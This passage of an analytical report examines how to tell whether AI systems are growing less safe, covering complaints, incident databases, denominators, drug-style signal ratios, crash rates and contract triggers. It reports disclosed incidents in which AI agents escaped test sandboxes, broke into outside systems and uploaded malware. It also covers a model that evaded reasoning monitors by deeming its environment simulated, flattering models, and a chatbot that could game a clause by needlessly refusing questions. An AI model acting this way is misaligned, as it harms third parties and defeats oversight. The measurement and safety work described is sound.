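Complaints are more useful when they describe a distinctive symptom, because such a symptom is rare in a healthy system. A hundred posts calling a chatbot "dumber" may be ordinary grumbling, since many people find it disappointing on any given day, whereas few see it switch to Korean halfway through an English answer. After OpenAI's engineers found the bug in Codex, they could attribute the reported language switches to it, even though the bug affected few sessions.

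A reproducible example is better still, because the provider can run it on both the old and new versions instead of relying on the user's memory. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most commonly, the user had given the model full access to the computer without the usual protections. The model tried to redefine the location of the user's home folder for temporary work, then deleted the real folder by mistake. These few precise reports showed that the danger existed, but not whether it was more common than with earlier models.

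Whether complaints are independent matters more than how many there are. In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, some people describe a program that hangs, one asks whether there is an outage, and others complain of poor work. People who replied "Me too" may have had different problems, or may have started looking for faults because of the thread, so there may be less agreement than there appears to be. Reports of the same symptom from separate users, made before it becomes news, are much stronger evidence.

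Complaints that start suddenly just after a change listed in the provider's change log are useful evidence, but less so when changes are frequent. Suppose a provider makes one change a month on a random day. The chance that it falls within the three days before complaints begin is 3/30, or 10 per cent. With ten such changes a month, the chance that at least one falls in those three days is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, so matching dates alone are weak evidence. A match is more convincing if the complaints come only from people who received the change, or if they stop when the provider reverses it.

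### Why pleasing but harmful answers draw few complaints

Users complain when they notice a problem, blame the system for it and think it worth reporting. A programmer whose code fails has an obvious reason to complain, but a user who is told that a foolish plan is brilliant may be happy with the answer and may never connect it with what happens later. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found that troubling conversations received above-average approval from users.

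Complaints can fall even as harm increases. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 factual mistakes a week and users report 5 per cent of them, while it gives 1,000 harmfully flattering answers and users report 0.5 per cent. The provider receives 505 complaints a week. An update then cuts the mistakes to 8,000 but triples the harmfully flattering answers to 3,000. If reporting rates stay the same, complaints fall by 18 per cent, to 415.

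Users objected to the GPT-4o update within days, probably because the model became more flattering so suddenly and strongly that it made many people uncomfortable. A model that grew slightly more flattering each month might never provoke the same reaction. To find a gradual change like this, the provider has to grade randomly chosen conversations, including those that users liked, and ask some users weeks later how the model's advice turned out.

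Users of Grok's image editor got the images they requested, which harmed the people pictured. Women complained because the images appeared publicly on X, where they or people they knew could see them. When someone makes the same image in Grok's private app, the woman in it may never find out, and a provider that counts complaints would then miss the case.

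## Incident counts and their missing denominators

Harm that users never report to the provider can still come to light through a newspaper, a court case or a researcher. Several organisations collect such cases as incidents, meaning reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Their totals have climbed steeply. But totals also climb when more people use AI, when reporters and editors look harder, and when companies publish more, so the increase alone does not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous, though people often quote it as proof.

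### What the public counts contain

The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors turn media reports into numbered entries. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* listed number 1697 as the newest entry in late September 2026. That entry concerned a police officer who had used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing, so the database covers much more than chatbots. Entries can also appear years after the event, as editors had just added cases from 2022 and 2024.

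The editors added 101 entries between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 108 in the next three months (Atherton's February 2026 roundup). Judging by the entry numbers, they added another 109 by the end of April. Between May and July 2026 they added 148, a rise of 36 per cent. In the August edition, Atherton (2026) warned readers not to treat clusters in this batch as a measure of how often harm occurred. He had noticed reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, equal to more than a third of the increase of 39.

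The longer trend is much steeper. The educational group Globaia, citing Stanford University's AI Index, puts the database's count at fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the count grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out that these figures aren't final, because the editors keep adding incidents to past years.

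*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD automatically counts AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. A news service groups articles into events, and language models label each event as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. Another model then merges events that look the same. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to be recorded as a separate event, and the OECD does not independently check the news stories. The overview gives two different averages for the monitor's output, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

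The total is unstable too. OECD's *AIM* showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 when its newest entry was from 16 September. Merging duplicates or relabelling old events could explain the drop. Many of the entries are warnings about the future. The monitor logged two separate hazards when AI executives called for slower development on safety grounds on 12 September, so the count can rise when people worry more, even if no more goes wrong.

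According to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator is the amount of news, so if coverage of AI companies' finances doubles, the share falls even if just as many people get hurt. Such shares measure media attention, and an OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sensibly uses them to track how that attention moves among 14 themes.

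Smaller collections have the same limits. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 cyberattacks in which attackers used or probably used AI: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. It grades each case by strength of evidence and rates 146 as confirmed. It warns that its counts cover "what got noticed and written up". Only 57 of the cases have sources from two or more independent publishers.

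The incidents that companies disclose themselves differ from those in the AI Incident Database. In an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2 per cent of the database's incidents had occurred before a system's release, and people had caused about half on purpose. Most of the cases that AI companies disclosed in 2026 came from training, testing or internal use. A combined count would mix crimes committed with finished products and accidents in laboratories. There is no common standard for deciding which to count. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents.

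### When reports and use grow together

Suppose that a chatbot was the subject of 40 incident reports last year and 100 this year. Headlines would call this a rise of 150 per cent. But if the number of conversations grew from 2 billion to 5 billion, the rate stayed the same:

40 / 2 billion = 20 per billion

100 / 5 billion = 20 per billion

More people were hurt, but each conversation was no more likely to lead to a report.

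The denominator has to include only conversations in which the harm could occur. If all the reports concern personal advice, and conversations of that kind grew only from 1 billion to 1.25 billion, the rate doubled from 40 to 80 per billion. A provider that divides by all conversations would hide this deterioration, because it would also count the growth in unrelated conversations, perhaps about programming.

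The share of harms that people report can change as well. Suppose people reported one in ten harmful cases last year and one in twenty this year. The reports then represent 400 cases last year and 2,000 this year, and the true rate doubled from 200 to 400 per billion, although reports per billion stayed at 20. Reports per billion can therefore conceal a worsening problem, even though they avoid the exaggeration that can come from counting reports without a denominator.

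### The disclosures of autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that should have been isolated from the internet. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed more cases, many of them already months old. The table lists five, with dates from Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*, Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), and Anthropic.

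| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploaded files without asking the user | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | 11 months |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 8 months |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | May 2026 | 18 September 2026 | 4 months |
| OpenAI agent entered an Australian health-statistics site | 18 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 14 weeks |
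| Claude sent a false tip to a police website | 18 July 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 12 weeks |

These cases look like a burst of misconduct in September and October 2026 when charted by date of disclosure, but the events were spread over ten months, and none took place after July. Charts by date of event can mislead too, because recent events have had less time to surface. The latest months will usually show fewer cases than they will a year later, so a fall at the end of such a chart isn't yet a sign of improvement.

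The number of known cases depends heavily on the search. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, it found a set that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, the one from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

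Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000, and four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million. Neither figure is Claude's rate of misconduct. Anthropic chose the first set because the model might have had internet access, while the first pass found no sign of internet access in 98 per cent of the second set. A meaningful rate would be the number of incidents divided by the number of runs in which the model could reach an outside system.

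Even a thorough search misses incidents that its tools don't recognise. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious of the incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to report that nobody was being harmed. If later models become better at this kind of rationalising, these monitors could report fewer incidents while the models' conduct gets worse.

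What counts as one incident matters as much. OpenAI refers to one "wiki incident", in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a single wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Anthropic's four incidents consisted of seven test runs. One of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September covered 27 summaries in which a model had written itself improper instructions.

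The cases were also not all independent. The same partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Ortutay reports that Meta's incident was caused by the same test environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed, and that the security firm Irregular ran the tests in both Meta's and Google's cases. One contractor's mistake can therefore look like several companies losing control of their models at the same time.

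On 26 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. The figure came from unnamed sources. It included both successful and failed attempts, and both real-world events and internal tests. In some of the tests, staff were trying to make models misbehave. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused harm.

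In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, contrasted the new figure with the "dozens" mentioned a few days earlier. The number of known episodes had risen, but showing that misconduct itself had risen would require an equally thorough search of an earlier period for comparison. Marcus had a stronger argument when he asked about the episodes that fell outside "most", because a serious harm matters whether or not it is part of a trend.

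Mills also points out that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic designed one test so that Claude Opus 5.5 could solve the task only by escaping its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in. The model tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, and 2 million would produce 30,000. A company that tests ten times as much will find about ten times as many episodes, even if its models behave as before.

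### Events in tests and events in public use

OpenAI found all six of its September cases during training or evaluation, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, also covers events before or outside public use. It groups them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, working around a restriction on data, and getting around limits in one of Claude's tools. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the conduct much less severe than in the four security-test incidents.

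The October report was also part of an effort to publish such findings more often. OpenAI introduced a procedure for regular disclosures in September. Both decisions are welcome, and they will increase the number of published incidents even if nothing else changes.

A tested model may also lack protections that its public version has. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The company later found that the safeguards it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. This is somewhat reassuring for users, although Anthropic already knew which attacks the safeguards had to stop. The incidents are therefore better evidence about the worst case, when other protections fail, than about the risk in an ordinary conversation. They don't show that the public versions of Claude or ChatGPT became more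 harmful per use.

The most serious of Anthropic's four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute also reported an incident in its own testing of that model. In Anthropic's incident, the model uploaded malicious software to a public repository and got into a real security company's database. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation Anthropic built to resemble the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. This improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

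An invented example shows why this makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose an old model attacks in 50 per cent of runs and never mentions a test. A new model mentions a test in 80 per cent of runs. It attacks in 10 per cent of those runs and 50 per cent of the rest, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 per cent. The new model looks much safer, but in runs where it doesn't mention a test, it attacks as often as the old one. Splitting the runs like this is useful but not conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

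Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. The newer Claude models might have held back if they had believed real people could get hurt, or they might have used the simulation as an excuse, as Mythos 5 apparently did on the real internet.

The newer models probably improved, because they also showed less biased reasoning in a separate Anthropic test. But a fall from 80 to 30 per cent in a simulation doesn't mean attacks on real targets would fall by the same proportion.

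### How drug regulators find signals

Drug regulators have worked with missing denominators for decades. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but the regulators often don't know how many people took the drug, and many side effects go unreported. They therefore investigate when a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug.

The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of one product's reports that mention a given harm by the same share for all other products. The table applies it to an invented chatbot.

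| | Reports of self-harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Other versions | 60 | 6,000 | 1% |

The ratio is 3% / 1% = 3. Self-harm is three times as common among reports on the new version as among reports on the others.

Evans, Waller and Davis set out the customary thresholds in 2001, in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports*. A signal needs at least three reports of the harm, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the shares were equal, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the 5 per cent significance level. If the 90 self-harm reports in the example were spread evenly over all 7,000 reports, the new version would have about 13 instead of 30. This difference gives a chi-squared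 value of about 27, so the example passes all three thresholds.

Passing these thresholds justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. Evans and colleagues applied them to 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. About 70 per cent were side effects that doctors already recognised, so the method finds real problems. Another 13 per cent probably came from the disease being treated, and 17 per cent needed further evaluation. Chatbot reports can also reflect users' existing conditions. If people in distress prefer a particular version because it seems warmer, that version will attract more reports of self-harm even if its answers are no worse.

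News coverage alone could produce the ratio of 3. Suppose the new version starts with 980 reports, of which 10, or about 1 per cent, concern self-harm, the same share as for the other versions. A newspaper then describes a death and names the new version. Twenty families now report experiences they had not thought to report before, which brings the totals to 30 self-harm reports out of 1,000. The ratio rises from 1 to 3, although the chatbot has not changed and nobody else has come to harm.

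An analyst can test this explanation by recalculating the ratio using only reports filed before the article appeared. In this example, the signal would disappear. If it were already present in those earlier reports, the article could not have caused it. News about chatbots in general distorts the ratio less because it prompts reports about every version.

The ratio can also rise because something else improved. A new version might initially draw 3,000 reports, 30 of them (1 per cent) about self-harm, giving a ratio of 1. If engineers then fix a bug that caused 2,000 complaints about lost files, the 30 self-harm reports make up 3 per cent of the remaining 1,000, and the ratio rises to 3. But if an update doubles every kind of harm, the shares don't change and the ratio stays at 1. The method is good at finding a harm that stands out from the rest, but it can't detect a general decline in safety.

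Comparing versions also requires incident reports that identify the version. At least seven of the 11 entries about chatbots and personal harm in Atherton's August roundup have titles that name only "ChatGPT". *AI Hacking Incidents* names a model in 119 of its 289 cases. Unless the full reports give a snapshot or at least a date of use, nobody can calculate a ratio between versions.

### Crashes per mile

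At least nine of the 148 entries in the same roundup concern driverless taxis. In one, a taxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and in another, a taxi reportedly blocked an ambulance. These entries alone don't show whether such taxis are more or less dangerous than human drivers. Better data exist, because US regulators require companies to report crashes, and Waymo, which runs the largest American service, publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a person at the wheel.

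Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used both in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, which compared Waymo's record up to January 2025 with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same places. Waymo's rate of intersection crashes between vehicles was 96 per cent lower for crashes with a reported injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent lower for crashes in which an airbag went off. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

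People still dispute how fair the comparison is. The researchers worked for Waymo. The human figures depend on police reports, and police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas an automated car records almost everything. Analysts can correct for unreported human crashes only by estimating how many there are. An error in that estimate would matter little for the largest difference. If the human benchmark were a third too high, the 96 per cent reduction would become about 95 per cent.

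Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy a comparison, because the human record includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. An attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. For a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, the average may still be the right benchmark, since the taxis would replace the drivers in that record.

The evidence on deaths has a more serious gap. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated car safety, has argued that the companies' cars have driven too few miles to establish whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the US rate of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles, so a record without deaths would prove very little.

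A comparison with humans also isn't enough to detect deterioration, because a car could be much safer than a human driver and still be twice as dangerous as it was the month before. Waymo updates its software, and a record that pools several years could hide a recent decline. Knowing the miles driven on each software version makes it simple to check for one. Suppose a fleet has a well-established rate of one injury crash per million miles and drives 10 million miles a month. It would normally have about 10 such crashes a month. If the rate doubled, it would have about 20, which is enough for a fair chance of detecting the change within a month.

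Chatbot providers could publish a similar figure. Instead of miles, it would count occasions on which the harm could occur, such as conversations in which the user mentions suicidal thoughts. Providers would have to estimate this number with a grader, so it would be less exact than an odometer reading. But if they published it for each version alongside the incidents they had confirmed, outsiders could at least tell growth in use from growth in risk.

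### When one incident is enough

A single incident can settle a question without a denominator if it shows a failure that the system was supposed to make impossible. In Anthropic's security tests, Claude was told that it had no internet access. One run in which the model reached a real company's systems proved that the isolation had failed and that Anthropic had to repair the test environment, however many other runs had stayed within it.

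Many safety claims are about probability. Suppose a provider says that its chatbot gives instructions for a certain crime in at most 1 of every 10 million conversations. If the chatbot does so within the first 10,000 conversations, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of that would be at most 0.1 per cent if the claim were true. If it does so once in the first 20 million, that is no evidence against the claim, because the claimed rate would produce up to two cases on average.

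Evidence can disprove a safety claim without showing that the model has become less safe. The weakness may have been there since release, as with a newly published jailbreak. The provider may need to act immediately, but the latest update didn't necessarily cause the problem.

A single incident can show a decline if investigators trace it to a dated change. Drug regulators similarly ask whether a patient's symptom stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it returned when the patient took it again. This kind of test is easier and usually safer with software. An engineer can run the conversation that led to the incident on the old and new versions, then remove the suspected change and restore it.

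Suppose the new version repeats the harmful answer in 40 of 50 attempts and the old version in none of 50. If removing one line from the system prompt stops the failures and restoring it brings them back, that line caused them. The provider now knows that the system got worse in this situation, although the incident began with one user. It still needs live traffic to find out how often other users get into the same situation.

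Repeated runs matter because any single outcome, good or bad, may be luck. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the targets as real systems. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it went on attacking in most of the runs, so the original stop was weak evidence of a working safeguard.

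## Triggers in contracts

The evidence described so far doesn't oblige anyone to act. A hospital with good evidence that its chatbot has become less safe may have no right to an explanation, or to the previous version, unless its contract provides one. The contract needs triggers, which are conditions that oblige someone to report, re-test, restrict or withdraw the system.

### What a supplier can promise

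A customer can ask for notice of changes, a fixed snapshot with an end date, agreed tests, access to logs, a right to roll back, and a right to suspend or end the service. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, now puts several of these into its contracts. Its clause took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, and overrides conflicting terms of service.

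Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that suppliers must tell the government within seven days of identifying any material change that weakens safeguards, materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The notice may therefore come long after the change takes effect. For example, the bug that made Claude Code forgetful went live on 26 March 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. If a clause like this had applied and engineers had identified the harmful change on the day of the fix, a notice on 17 April would still have been on time.

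A June draft also required 30 days' notice before planned material changes and immediate notice of emergency ones. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that suppliers also had to describe any available rollback. At a public session in July, critics called the 30-day and seven-day periods commercially impracticable, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Their objection to advance notice was reasonable, because customers stay exposed while a supplier waits 30 days to repair a security hole, but an exception for urgent repairs solves this problem.

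Notice of a model change is of little use if the customer loses the old version before they can test the new one. The final GSA clause requires the supplier to make "reasonable efforts" to offer both models together for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one, according to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026). If another company controls the model, the supplier need only pass on the retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. A reseller can't promise access to a snapshot after the developer shuts it down.

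Ordinary commercial terms also limit how long a snapshot stays available. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that one snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November 2026. A customer should name the host, the dated snapshot and the end date in its contract, because retirement dates differ between hosts and a general product name can start to refer to a new version.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offers public bodies in Europe a non-binding template (Inside Privacy, *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*). The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, and keep it compliant until the contract ends. The supplier must also keep the logs it controls until then and hand them over, with real-time access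 as an option. But the template leaves the required accuracy levels blank, so a buyer who copies it without adding numbers has little to enforce.

The buyer can audit the supplier once a year, or after a "substantial modification", which the template defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A buyer who has already used the annual audit may therefore have to show that a change affected compliance before it can audit the supplier to find out. If an audit finds defects and the supplier doesn't fix them by a reasonable deadline, the supplier is in default.

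The US government can suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the supplier may also owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25 per cent of the affected order (at most $1 million on a $4 million order). Private customers are more likely to get a right to suspend that depends on agreed evidence, since few could obtain one that requires no reason.

### A change, a rate or an event

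A contract can require action when the supplier changes something, when a measured rate crosses a limit, or when someone comes to harm.

| Trigger | Who usually holds the evidence | How someone could game it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the system | Supplier | Calling a change minor, or not testing its effects | Re-testing a harmless update |
| A rate above a limit | Whoever has the logs and the grader | Tuning the system to the test, or changing the grader | Rolling back a good update |
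| A harmful event | Users, the customer, sometimes the press | Supplier defines harm narrowly, or customer provokes an event to escape the contract | Suspending a service that people need |

A trigger based on changes to the system gives the earliest warning, and a dated log is enough to prove the change. But most changes are harmless. If a supplier makes ten a month and the customer takes two working days to test each, testing takes up almost the whole month. The customer can ask for a log of every change and run full tests only when the weights, system prompt, filters or routing change. This trigger also misses changes in users and faults that the supplier doesn't know about.

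A trigger based on events needs no statistics, but growth in use can set it off. If a system gives one harmful answer per 100,000 conversations, a service with a million conversations a month will produce about ten each month. A clause that allowed suspension after any harmful answer would permit suspension almost every month, even if the system never changed. Such a clause makes sense only for an event that the supplier has promised to make impossible. For other events, an investigation is a more proportionate first response.

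A trigger based on a rate relates most directly to safety, but the parties have to agree on how to measure the rate. One dispute is whether the supplier should see the test. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government keep its questions and methods secret. A supplier can't tune its model to questions it hasn't seen, but critics at the July session objected that it could face suspension over a test it had no way to check. The parties could publish the metric and pass mark, keep the questions secret, and let an independent expert inspect them if the supplier disputes a result. Secrecy also doesn't solve another problem raised at the session, which is that models may recognise a test and behave differently.

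The contract also has to set out who pays for false alarms. Under the European template, the buyer pays for the auditor. The buyer normally also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, unless the audit finds a breach. This discourages frivolous audits, but it may also deter a small public body with a reasonable suspicion.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that each kind of evidence trigger a different duty. A change to a component, such as a filter or system prompt, would require disclosure. A measurable drift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A large shift in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and warn that providers' models may do well on the chosen tests while getting worse elsewhere. Changing the tests regularly would reduce this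 risk but not remove it.

### A specimen clause

Suppose a hospital group buys a chatbot that handles 200,000 conversations a month. In the first month, 80 per cent are routine, such as booking appointments, and 20 per cent concern symptoms. The contract might contain these terms:

1. An answer is unsafe if it breaks the medical rules attached to this contract.
2. Each month, the hospital picks 10,000 routine conversations and 10,000 symptom conversations at random from the logs. It calculates the unsafe rate for each kind and combines them in the first month's proportions, 80 to 20.
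3. The same version of the grader marks every sample, and clinicians chosen by both sides check its flags. If that version becomes unavailable, its replacement must also re-mark the first month's sample.
4. The trigger applies if the 99 per cent confidence interval for the change since the first month lies entirely above zero.
5. The supplier must then restore the first month's version within two working days, including its prompt, filters and settings. It must keep that version available for the whole contract, and may keep any urgent security repairs in place.
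6. If the supplier believes that a change in users caused the rise, it must show this within ten working days by giving the month's sampled conversations to both versions. It succeeds if the old version's answers account for at least three quarters of the rise. The hospital must disclose any change it made to who can use the chatbot.
7. If the supplier succeeds, it may bring back the new version, but both sides must agree on safeguards for the new users within 14 days.
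8. If the supplier doesn't succeed and the trigger still applies in the next monthly sample, the hospital may suspend the service or leave without charge.

The combined figure is a standardised rate, so a change in the recorded mix can't raise it. The table compares this clause with a simpler one that applies whenever the raw rate (the unsafe share of all conversations) is more than 50 per cent above the first month's, which here means above 21. All rates are per 10,000 conversations.

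| Case | Routine / symptom share | Routine / symptom rate | Raw rate | Simple clause applies? | Standardised rate | Specimen clause applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 80% / 20% | 5 / 50 | 14 | – | 14 | – |
| Flu season | 50% / 50% | 5 / 50 | 27.5 | Yes | 14 | No |
| Update doubles both rates | 80% / 20% | 10 / 100 | 28 | Yes | 28 | Yes |
| Same update, fewer symptom questions | 95% / 5% | 10 / 100 | 14.5 | No | 28 | Yes |
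| Update raises both rates by a fifth | 80% / 20% | 6 / 60 | 16.8 | No | 16.8 | No |
| Symptom questions become riskier | 80% / 20% | 5 / 100 | 24 | Yes | 24 | Yes |

In flu season, the simple clause would penalise the supplier because more patients asked about symptoms, even though the chatbot answered each kind of question as safely as before. The clause also would not be triggered by an update that made every kind of conversation twice as risky if symptom questions became rarer in the same month.

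When an update doubles both rates, the standardised rate rises by 14 per 10,000. Each kind contributes its squared share times its rate, divided by its sample size, to the variance of the month's standardised rate. Adding the two months' variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.95 per 10,000, so the 99 per cent interval is 14 ± 2.576 × 3.95, or about 4 to 24. The trigger applies because the whole interval is above zero. With these sample sizes, the clause would detect such a doubling in about 83 per cent of months. An unchanged system would set it off in about 0.5 per cent of months, so the risk of any false alarm in a year is at most about 6 per cent.

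For the smaller increase, from 14 to 16.8, the interval runs from a fall of about 6 to a rise of about 12. The hospital therefore can't demand a rollback, although the supplier hasn't shown that nothing changed.

The last case is most likely to end in a dispute. Patients may have started asking about chest pain instead of colds, which the two categories don't distinguish. If the old version gives 95 unsafe answers per 10,000 of the new symptom conversations, its standardised rate is 23. The change in questions then accounts for 9 points of the 10-point rise, and the supplier has made its case. If the old version gives only 60, its rate is 16, so the change accounts for only 2 points and the rollback stands. These shares are rough because the 10-point rise has an interval from about 1 to 19. The parties could require a larger sample for this step.

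The supplier should have to prove that a change in patients was the cause, even though it doesn't choose them, because it holds the old version and is the only party that can run this test. The standardised rate already protects it from changes in the recorded mix of patients. If the hospital had to prove that patients were not the cause, a supplier could win the dispute by deleting the old version. The hospital knows whether it has opened a new clinic or advertised the chatbot to teenagers, so it should have to disclose that.

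A chatbot could satisfy the clause by refusing every question about symptoms, which would keep its unsafe rate very low. The hospital should therefore measure needless refusals in the same samples and limit them as well. The clause also works only with a lot of traffic. A clinic with 5,000 conversations a month would expect about 7 unsafe answers, too few to tell a doubling from chance in a single month. Such a clinic would do better with a fixed test set and a right to replay old conversations.

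### Tests that the customer runs before an update

A customer can also set its own rules for adopting a model update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) calls these rules "production contracts", although the supplier doesn't have to agree to them. The customer writes down what its software needs from the model, groups its tests by type of risk, and adopts an update only if every group meets its own threshold. In the paper's example of a programming assistant, more than 95 per cent of database code must pass its tests, every structured output must have the correct format, and no code may violate the security rules.

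The researchers tried the idea with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Login and database code stayed fairly stable from model to model, but output that had to follow a strict format varied more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in unrequested data. Such changes can break a customer's software, like the formatting marks that GPT-4 added in 2023.

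The trial is too small to establish how often updates cause such problems. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which the researchers took as a sign of a silent change to the infrastructure. Chance is also a plausible explanation. If an unchanged model fails a test in one run out of ten, there is about a 24 per cent chance that it will pass all five runs one day and fail at least one of five the next.

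Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that strict ones could cause many false alarms. For example, if the threshold is zero violations, an acceptable model that breaks a security rule in 0.5 per cent of answers will fail a test of 200 answers 63 per cent of the time. The customer should either set a limit that allows for chance or have a person inspect each violation before blocking the update.

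These checks also depend on access to the old version. A customer who uses a model name that automatically switches to a new version may discover a problem only after that version is live, and then needs another model to fall back on. The test tools can also be shut down. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026, the day the Claude snapshot was due to retire, so Zava advises customers to check both dates.

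### Terms that may deter outside testing

Some suppliers' terms could discourage the tests that would reveal a decline. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they examined restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that may deter outsiders. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against competing uses, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. The hosting company Together AI also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

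In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The dispute was between rivals, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would act against a university testing for safety. Developers have a fair reason to stop competitors from using their services to copy their models. But a researcher can't know in advance how a company will interpret a vague rule, and losing access could end a long series of measurements.

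Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a regulatory safe harbour, which would protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. These conditions would help separate safety research from copying by rivals. They might also exclude a bank testing its own supplier's model, or an auditor the bank pays.

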